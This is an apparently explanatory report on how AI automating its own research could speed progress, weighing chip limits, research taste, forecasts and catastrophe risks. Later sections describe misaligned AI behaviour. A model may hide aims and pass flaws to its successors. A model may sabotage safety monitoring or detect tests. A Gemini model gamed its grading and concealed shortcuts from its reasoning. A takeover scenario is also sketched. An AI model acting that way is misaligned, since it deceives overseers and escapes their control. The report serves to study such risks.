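A deeper problem is that the formula comes from economists' models of whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. But full automation could multiply research labour hundreds of times within months. Taken literally, the formula implies that infinitely many researchers would finish all research immediately, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

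### How fast and how far

Later in 2025, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* added a starting speed and a stopping point to the model. Its scenario replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

Five researchers surveyed estimated, on average, that this would make AI progress five times as fast. If software accounts for half of progress, it would have to improve about ten times as fast for that to happen. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

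The stopping point is even more uncertain. Forethought guessed that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. It based this guess partly on a comparison with people, who learn far more efficiently than AI. In the model, *r* gradually falls to zero as software approaches the limit.

With a median *r* of 1.2, these assumptions gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, came out three years before ChatGPT. The calculation assumes that companies never pause to check that a new system is safe or to understand what it does.

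Most of the compression in a typical case comes from the starting speed rather than the runaway. If software improved eight times as fast for a year without accelerating further, it would make eight years of progress, which Forethought counts as four years of overall AI progress. The runaway may be short. If *r* starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the limit, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings. In the middle of Forethought's range, the limit is about 36 doublings away, so progress would accelerate for only six of them, and its pace would rise by at most about half. With a much higher *r*, progress would accelerate for longer and its pace would rise more.

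### The shortage of chips

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. This is the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion. Economists use a CES production function ("constant elasticity of substitution") to describe how well one input can replace another. With equal weights, it is

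*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *R* is research output per month, *L* is labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1. The number ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(*L* × *C*), where extra labour always raises output, but by less and less. When ρ is below 0, a shortage of either input limits output.

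Now let labour grow without limit while computing power stays at 1. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero, and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ). That equals 4 for ρ = −0.5 and 32 for ρ = −0.2:

| Labour | Output if ρ = −0.5 | Output if ρ = −0.2 | Output if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | Unlimited |

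The three columns are close together at ten times the labour, which may be about the most extra labour any AI company has had so far. It is therefore hard to tell from existing data which column is right, even though they imply very different futures.

If the supply of chips is fixed, any negative ρ eventually stops runaway progress, however high *r* is, because output reaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. A ceiling of 4 would stop it almost immediately, but a ceiling of 32 would allow years of progress in a few months. Forethought's simulations set ρ at 0, so they have no ceiling.

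### How much computing power matters

Even at ρ = 0, a fixed supply of chips makes runaway progress harder. If computing power has exponent ε and labour has exponent 1 − ε, adding researchers produces only 1 − ε times the percentage gain it would if chips grew in proportion. Progress can therefore run away on labour alone only if *r*, defined for growth in both inputs together, exceeds 1/(1 − ε).

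Estimates of ε vary widely. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, researchers guessed that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress 40% more slowly, which implies an ε of about 0.22. The formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic's acceleration uses 0.45. In a competitive market, an input's exponent should match its share of spending, and AI companies probably spend around two-thirds of their research money on computing power, which implies an ε of about 0.67. Under these three estimates, *r* would have to exceed 1.3, 1.8 and 3 respectively for runaway progress.

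The last figure would probably rule out a runaway. Between late 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, *r* is just below 1. Holding chips fixed reduces it to about 0.3, and each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the one before.

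However, a company's spending may not show what its researchers could do without the chips. Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early, or work on prompts and supporting software, which need few large experiments.

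This reply works only if results from small experiments hold for large models. Better software also makes the best models more powerful, so if researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, the number of useful experiments may not rise at all. One small warning is that a method from the weak-to-strong agents scored well on a small model but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Forethought also accepts that researchers have probably found the easy ideas at each new scale of computing, and a fixed supply of chips would not allow new scales.

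Better experiments could settle more of this than more argument about old data. A company could randomly give some researchers more computing power than others and compare how many useful ideas each group found. It could also test how many ideas that worked in small training runs still work in large ones. A third test could measure how much past progress came from better training data, which may be harder to improve without new sources. Only the largest companies could afford to run these tests at the scale of their best models.

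Training time is a related obstacle, since the most powerful models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay a runaway rather than prevent it, because companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train a model that is effectively ten times as large in a third of the time. But using gains this way makes each generation's improvement smaller.

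Real companies would also keep buying chips, which would relax the limit. The fixed-chip calculation tests whether progress could run away without additional chips.

### What elite taste adds

When chips are scarce, the quality of each experiment matters more than the number of researchers proposing them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore puts research taste at the centre of its forecast. The project, which also published *AI 2027*, multiplies two quantities:

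research effort = taste × experiment throughput

The model calculates research throughput from coding labour and computing power, using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It then multiplies throughput by the company's research taste. The function's substitution parameter, ρ, is estimated at about −0.16. Because ρ is negative, adding coding labour alone can raise throughput only up to a ceiling, which would be near 90 times the baseline if the two inputs had equal weights. This estimate is very uncertain. The model's 90% range for the effect of unlimited coding labour runs from doubling the pace of research to multiplying it by about 200.

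The model sets the median human researcher at an AI company to a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7 and so makes 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. Each standard deviation of taste multiplies progress by about 1.5.

AI takes over from every researcher whose research taste is worse than its own. An AI with median taste would replace the bottom half and raise the company's average taste by only about 12%. An AI as good as the best researcher in a thousand would raise it 3.4-fold. Suppose throughput could rise at most fourfold. Unlimited AI coders with no better taste than the staff could then at most quadruple the pace of research, but with top human taste they could make it more than 13 times as fast.

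Forecasts for "expert-level" AI can therefore differ greatly depending on which experts the forecaster has in mind. Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier model, in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), estimated that an AI matching the best coders, but faster and cheaper, would make software progress about 5 times as fast, while one matching the best researchers would make it 25 times as fast. They thought there was a 15% chance that the first such coder would already have top research skills. If it didn't, they expected that people would need about four years to close the gap without AI, or about four months with its help.

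Nobody has measured the 3.7-fold gap directly. Epoch AI's *economics of superstar ai researchers* cautions that high pay is a poor guide to it, because top researchers may also be paid for knowing trade secrets and managing teams. The company average may be misleading too. If a few elite researchers already choose the most important experiments for everyone, the company already gets much of the benefit of their taste, and an AI that matched them would add less than the model predicts.

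The AI Futures Project also models how fast AI's taste improves. It measures AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. In its model, each tenfold increase raises AI's taste by a fixed number of human standard deviations. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can run away through taste alone, without more coders or chips.

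Suppose that each doubling of software makes the next one 30% harder. For progress to run away, AI's taste would have to improve by more than 30% with each doubling, or about two standard deviations for every tenfold increase in software. This kind of runaway progress happened in 38% of simulations with the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, considered most likely.

Human data cannot show whether taste keeps improving at that rate. In a survey of twelve people, the gain from each standard deviation seemed roughly constant up to the best researchers. If that continued, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much from each experiment, but no human has ever been that skilled. Taste probably also depends on having seen many experiments, and old lessons may stop applying as the field changes. If so, a shortage of chips would slow improvements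 in taste as well as the testing of ideas.

### Whether progress needs great ideas

Elite research taste matters less if Anthropic is right that AI advances mostly through routine scaling and fixing, with great ideas coming years apart. In that case, AI with only competent taste could do most of the work, and the resulting speedups could compound long before AI matched an elite researcher.

The NanoGPT speed runs give this some support. Invented ideas, as opposed to imported or adapted ones, account for only about 14% of the total speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. But a frontier AI company has fewer places to import ideas from than volunteers training a small model.

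Compounding also requires a steady supply of improvements to make. Suppose a great idea arrives every four years and opens up four years of ordinary improvements. Researchers who work eight times as fast would finish those improvements in six months, then wait three and a half years for the next great idea. Progress would come in a burst, but its long-run average rate would not change. Ordinary improvements probably don't run out this abruptly, but they do get harder to make.

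Past estimates of *r* don't avoid this problem, because they measure progress that elite scientists' great ideas helped to produce. An AI workforce that could make only ordinary improvements would probably have a lower *r*.

One great idea, the training method behind reasoning models, also seems to have caused the industry's speed-up in 2024. If it did, its effect was about as large as all of Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025. But many ordinary improvements in computing and engineering had to come first, and more were needed to turn the idea into useful products.

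In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. He expects models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run. But he doubts this will make the models very different in kind, and thinks good ideas will become more valuable as good engineering becomes easier to get. This fits the compute argument, in which the scarcest input limits progress.

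Research could keep accelerating even if AI did not supply the great ideas at first. Elite humans could still supply them, and might do so more often if AI let them test every hunch. AI might also find some by trying far more approaches than people can, as it has in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), takes recent progress in fields where results are easy to check as a sign of what is coming in AI research. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. However, it can take an expensive training run to find out whether an idea in AI is good, whereas a proof checker can verify a proof immediately.

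Anthropic's claim therefore makes a large burst of progress quite believable, even without AI that matches elite researchers. It supports acceleration that continues for many doublings much less strongly. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, and that the trend leads there only with enough computing power.

### From METR's report to a forecast

In an article published on 6 November 2026, the day after METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra argued that a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Superintelligence usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. She estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, and compares this to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She distinguishes this from giving each researcher the equivalent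 of ten colleagues, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have had the same effect.

A simple calculation shows how progress could compound so fast. Suppose Anthropic's pace of progress doubled smoothly over the year to October 2026, and that the same amount of progress always doubles the pace again. The next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so all the later doublings together would take one more year.

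But METR's data also fit a sudden jump followed by steadier progress, and a one-off increase would not keep doubling. Even holding the new pace takes more and more help from AI, so the acceleration would fade if that help stopped growing.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November at less than 4%.

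All the authors now think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

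| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of each further gain in AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's work AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

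The methods share much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so the agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks. If the company's overall acceleration is 1.3, the bottom of the range METR thought plausible, and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's effect is only about 1.2. Keeping only the simulations that match a surprising result is also risky. The model gave that result less than a 4% chance, so the remaining simulations may match it for the wrong reasons. The February date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller AI effect in May. They were still trying to find out why the model had been wrong.

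Their forecasts had already moved a long way in both directions. In April 2025, *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder in March 2027. In December 2025, the new model pushed the forecast for full automation of coding back by about three to five years. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo still gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Revising forecasts in response to new evidence is reasonable, but revisions this large suggest that these models cannot yet predict the date to within a year or two.

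Other forecasters also changed their minds after METR's report. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, but thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report.

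### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In late November, Kokotajlo discussed these forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They considered the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%, though in the conversation Erdil gave a range of 10–20% over the next three years.

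Erdil said the main difference was how strongly they believed in the software feedback loop. He does not think there is enough evidence that AI with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data could keep improving itself through many tenfold gains. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett had already doubted that the loop would last for more than one such gain. His median date for full automation is 2040.

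Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to then speed up enough to overcome AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn the same thing. His second prediction deserves more doubt than the first. A weakness that also makes AI worse at research would slow efforts to fix it, and a shortage of chips could still limit progress.

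Erdil still expects substantial change. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo also agree that a 20% chance of superintelligence before 2029 would be enough to require a serious plan.

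## How faster research could lead to catastrophe

Faster research could bring cures and cheap energy sooner, but it could also bring dangerous technologies sooner, leaving people too little time to prepare for them. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse make this case in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

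### A century of progress in a decade

The argument starts from how much faster AI research effort could grow than human effort, which grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of any given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, companies could run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster than human growth (2,400% compared with 4%). AI effort would double in less than three months, compared with about 18 years for human effort.

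Growth in the research done by AI has little effect on the world's total while AI does only a small part of it. Once AI does as much research as people do, that growth mostly determines how fast the total grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it fairly likely that AI would match the best human researchers within years.

They then used a standard economic model to calculate how much extra effort a century of progress in a decade would require:

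growth rate of technology ∝ *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

Here *S* is total research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent of 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that doubling the effort makes technology advance only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent of −2.4 makes discoveries harder as technology advances. The calculation has three steps:

1. For technology to advance ten times as fast, effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 22.
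2. To keep up that pace as discoveries get harder, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or about 29-fold over the decade.
3. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about 600-fold.

Their conservative scenario goes far beyond this, even though it assumes that power shortages stop training runs from growing, AI does not set off a software intelligence explosion, and other trends slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the model produces more than 300 years of progress.

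### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The model above counts thinking as the only input to research. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version in which thinking has an exponent of 0.7, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical work and equipment have an exponent of 0.3. If the physical part stays fixed, thinking has to grow about 7,000-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative scenario.

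Even this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. The result depends heavily on that assumption, as we can see by applying the CES function to thinking and laboratories instead of labour and chips. With the same weights, a fixed number of laboratories and ρ = −0.5, unlimited thinking would raise total research effort only 11-fold, and technology would advance at most six times as fast. With ρ = −0.2, technology could advance up to about 90 times as fast. Nobody has a reliable estimate of ρ for science as a whole.

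MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar concession in a footnote. If progress depends on the logarithm of effort, because most of the remaining work is waiting for one experiment after another, ten million times the effort would make technology advance only about 13 times as fast. Harder discoveries would reduce the speedup further, and they accept that their case "no longer seems clear" under that assumption.

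People who expect rapid progress give three reasons why the need for physical experiments might not prevent it. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and, later, robots to run them. And the average pace of research could be very high even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, because mathematics, computer science and simulation need few physical experiments.

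The last reply supports the headline figure better than it supports the fear of new weapons, because someone would have to build and test most of those weapons. This fits the events of 2026, with AI solving famous mathematical problems in days while drugs still take years to test. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are only partly right, dangers from software and from AI itself will probably arrive well before dangers from new physical technology.

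### Institutions and safety work fall behind

Research could speed up tenfold without elections, courts or safety committees speeding up at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

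Faster research could also leave too little time for safety testing. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new model properly. That delay is manageable if a new generation arrives every year, but if one arrives every two months, the company must either slow its research, which its competitors may not do, or skip some of the tests.

Many competent AI researchers would be enough to cause this problem, because the amount of work to review would overwhelm people. There are already small examples. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and that staff had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue. Within weeks, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and the people who had to fix them could not keep up. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the world is in the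 early stages of a "singularity", which he defines as a period when science advances faster than people can make sense of it.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

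Opinions are weaker evidence than published test results, but these employees have seen models that outsiders have not. If they are right, safety work has fallen behind even before AI has fully automated research. Separately, Clark reports that about 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

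Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the shadow evaluations, think the world will have more time than this suggests. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

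This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts quickly. It applies less to AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it works, as Anthropic's rapid handover of research work to Claude shows. Slow adoption can also increase the danger, since an organisation that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to adopt defences against it, while criminals can use AI without waiting for approval.

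### Errors and hidden aims pass to successors

If AI did most of the work of building new AI, it would write training data, design tests and mark answers for its own successor. A flaw could then spread as follows:

1. Training leaves a model with a bad habit or an unintended goal.
2. The model's work gives its successor the same flaw, by accident or on purpose.
3. The checks miss the flaw, perhaps because the same model helped to write them.

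Anthropic describes one possible future in which AI models' misbehaviour, rare today, becomes more frequent and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control of the models.

Faster research raises the yearly risk of a serious failure even if the checks stay just as good. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw that its developers miss. Going from one generation a year to ten would raise the chance of at least one such failure in a year from 5% to about 40%.

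A productive but careless AI workforce would spread many ordinary errors, even without great ability. Pursuing a hidden aim would demand more of a model, because it would have to do so consistently, recognise when people were watching and produce work good enough to satisfy reviewers. This skill at deception is different from elite skill at science, though a very good researcher would probably find it easier to hide flaws in technical work.

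Sabotage of safety monitoring would be especially dangerous because it could hide every other problem. Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon provide some reassurance. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

But a model that behaves well in a test may have detected that it is being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano made this point in a lecture in Toronto, where he said AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator appears to want. Google's result also cannot show how a more capable successor would behave after months of running research with little supervision.

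The same Google post describes an accident that shows how concealment can arise without any hidden aim. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer reading only the reasoning might have thought that the model had improved. People found this mistake, but in a company where AI ran hundreds of training runs a week, somebody would have to find every mistake like it.

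Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI is dangerous only if people give it power, and that organisations usually test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. This would catch most ordinary errors, but it is less effective against a model that behaves well until people trust it, a possibility that MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise. AI companies also have an unusually strong incentive to trust their models early, because their research slows whenever it has to wait for a person's decision.

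### Dangerous discoveries reach more people

A discovery can become more dangerous simply because more people can use it. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, there is about a 1% chance that one of them would release one. If AI gives that skill to ten million people, about ten of them would.

Competent AI can spread existing knowledge in this way, but inventing a new kind of weapon would probably require ability closer to the elite level and a laboratory or workshop.

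Cyberattacks provide the clearest evidence from 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper, more persistent and easier to carry out at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. AI has therefore already increased the harm from cyberattacks without making discoveries at the level of elite researchers.

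That assessment may not last. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title suggests a more serious view of what AI can do.

Defenders are getting faster too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to selected defenders and said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

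A single software fix can protect millions of computers, which gives defenders a large advantage. But each organisation has to install the fix, and attackers need to find only one that hasn't. Over time, AI could leave important software with far fewer flaws than it has now. The danger comes while AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a new vaccine has to go through trials, while software can be updated overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that cheaper genetic engineering could let more people make pathogens that spread faster, resist treatment and kill more of those they infect.

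For now, the need for laboratory work limits attackers as well as scientists. This protection would weaken if robots took over more of the work or simulations became much better.

Some defences would work against many pathogens, including unknown ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect outbreaks early and far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to disinfect indoor air. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour making society more resilient over trying to restrict who has powerful AI. But these defences could take years to build, so they would help in a sudden acceleration only if governments had started beforehand.

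### Owners of automated researchers gain decisive power

AI could also be dangerous when it works as its owners intend. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this check by supplying a workforce that always obeys. AI could do this if it were competent and loyal, even if it made no great discoveries.

Gaining power over other countries is harder, because it requires a technological lead so large that rivals cannot resist. If technology advanced ten times as fast as normal, a company or country six months ahead in AI could have a lead equal to five years of normal technological progress. That lead would be large but not necessarily decisive. The United States did not gain control of the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949.

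A six-month lead in AI would become a century's lead in weapons only if technology advanced 200 times as fast as normal. Cotra argues that how fast people expect technology to advance explains much of their disagreement about AI, including whether the first country to build AGI could impose its will on everyone else. A lead that large would probably require runaway progress, research ability well beyond that of today's elite researchers, and a way to build the new technology quickly.

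Small leads can also grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which growth keeps accelerating and the size of an economy at time *t* is e^(*t*²). If one country is always one unit of time ahead of another on the same curve, the ratio between their economies is

e^((*t*+1)²) / e^(*t*²) = e^(2*t*+1)

At *t* = 1 the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's, and at *t* = 2 it is about 150 times as large, even though the follower has made no mistakes and is no further behind in time.

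Such growth might come from robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could replace labour worth $250,000 a year, and so pay for itself in under six months. If robots could also build more robots and factories, a country with better AI could soon have far more industry than other countries.

So far, the leading companies are at a similar level. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month and released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Weak security also makes a monopoly less likely, because rivals can steal a company's methods.

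Axios reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would make it harder for criminals to use the models, but it could easily increase another danger by giving a few companies abilities that nobody else had.

### Christiano's warning

In November, Paul Christiano gave a warning that combined several of these dangers. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considered the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies raced ahead without precautions.

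His reasoning has four main steps:

1. AI is automating its own development, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of research labour.
2. Without a slowdown, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that this will produce superintelligence within a year.
3. If progress is that fast, people will quite likely lose control at some point. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to Patel.
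4. Companies that noticed the danger might be unable to slow down, because someone could steal their models or methods and carry on.

The hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month, together with METR's report on Anthropic, had changed his view of how soon this might happen. In his lectures, he also described how an AI system might take over. It could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other and make it unclear whether the AI, a company or the government was causing a crisis. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control before it spreads through the economy, in which case slow adoption would offer little protection.

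Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Fixing this would take at least several months and possibly a year. He also wants companies to stop training larger and smarter models until they and governments have better ways to slow down later.

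Christiano's figures imply about a 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover (10% divided by one-third), or more if nobody slowed down. Someone could accept that estimate and still see much less immediate danger. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert within three years. Combined with Christiano's implied 30%, that would mean a takeover risk of about 3–6% over that period. Most of the gap comes from how soon Christiano and Erdil each expect such AI.

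The argument about theft is more persuasive than the forecast because it does not depend on a particular date. An improvement that a rival can easily steal gives the company that made it little lasting advantage, and better security would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away. But a pause by a few companies would also let others catch up. Anthropic says that one company stopping alone would mainly change who was in front. Christiano admits that few people share his view, though he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

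### Could AI do the safety research?

Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. Anthropic also thinks models might find solutions people have missed. A company with a million AI researchers could assign many of them to safety, and agents have already made rapid progress on one safety problem in the weak-to-strong experiment.

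Much safety research is easy enough to check. AI can look for bugs in monitoring software, run thousands of tests for known kinds of misbehaviour, or find weaknesses in a company's security. Competent AI researchers would be very useful for this work.

The hardest part of safety research is judging whether a method will still work on a model more capable than any that exists. Developers can test the method only on current models, so someone has to decide whether the test resembles the future danger in the ways that matter. Bad ideas can also be harder to notice in safety research than in capabilities research, where they usually lower the next model's scores. A model built with a bad safety method may still look safe, especially if it can recognise tests.

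Developers also lack a reliable way to train or measure this judgment, as the models' low scores and the experts' disagreements on TASTE showed. If the AI researchers have hidden aims, their safety advice could also be wrong exactly where people are least able to check it.

Finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than producing a good one, so people could have models from different companies check each other's work instead of trusting a single system. But the models may share blind spots because they learned from similar data, and a person would still have to decide which one to believe when they disagreed.

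Safety research could fall behind capabilities research even if the AI systems doing it were honest. Suppose AI makes 60% of safety research ten times as fast, while the other 40% still depends on slow human judgment. Safety research overall would then be only about 2.2 times as fast. If capabilities research sped up tenfold because its results were easier to measure, the gap would grow. AI that was only competent could therefore be more dangerous in this respect than trustworthy AI with excellent judgment.

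Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could not solve every problem even if its safety research succeeded. Agreements to share power, for example, may be possible only before an intelligence explosion begins, when no company or country has a large enough lead to refuse.

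## Company rules triggered by research ability

Several AI companies have promised to take extra precautions once their models can do their researchers' work or greatly speed it up. In 2026 Anthropic and its outside reviewers disagreed about whether its models had already reached that point.

### Two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for automated research, which the company's models can cross in either of two ways:

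1. They could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress goes through a "dramatic acceleration", probably for reasons connected with automated research.

To meet the second test, the progress Anthropic observes or expects must be at least twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI. It must also be at least twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Finally, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, explains a large part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to still more acceleration.

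Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic stresses that doubling its researchers' productivity would speed up progress by much less.

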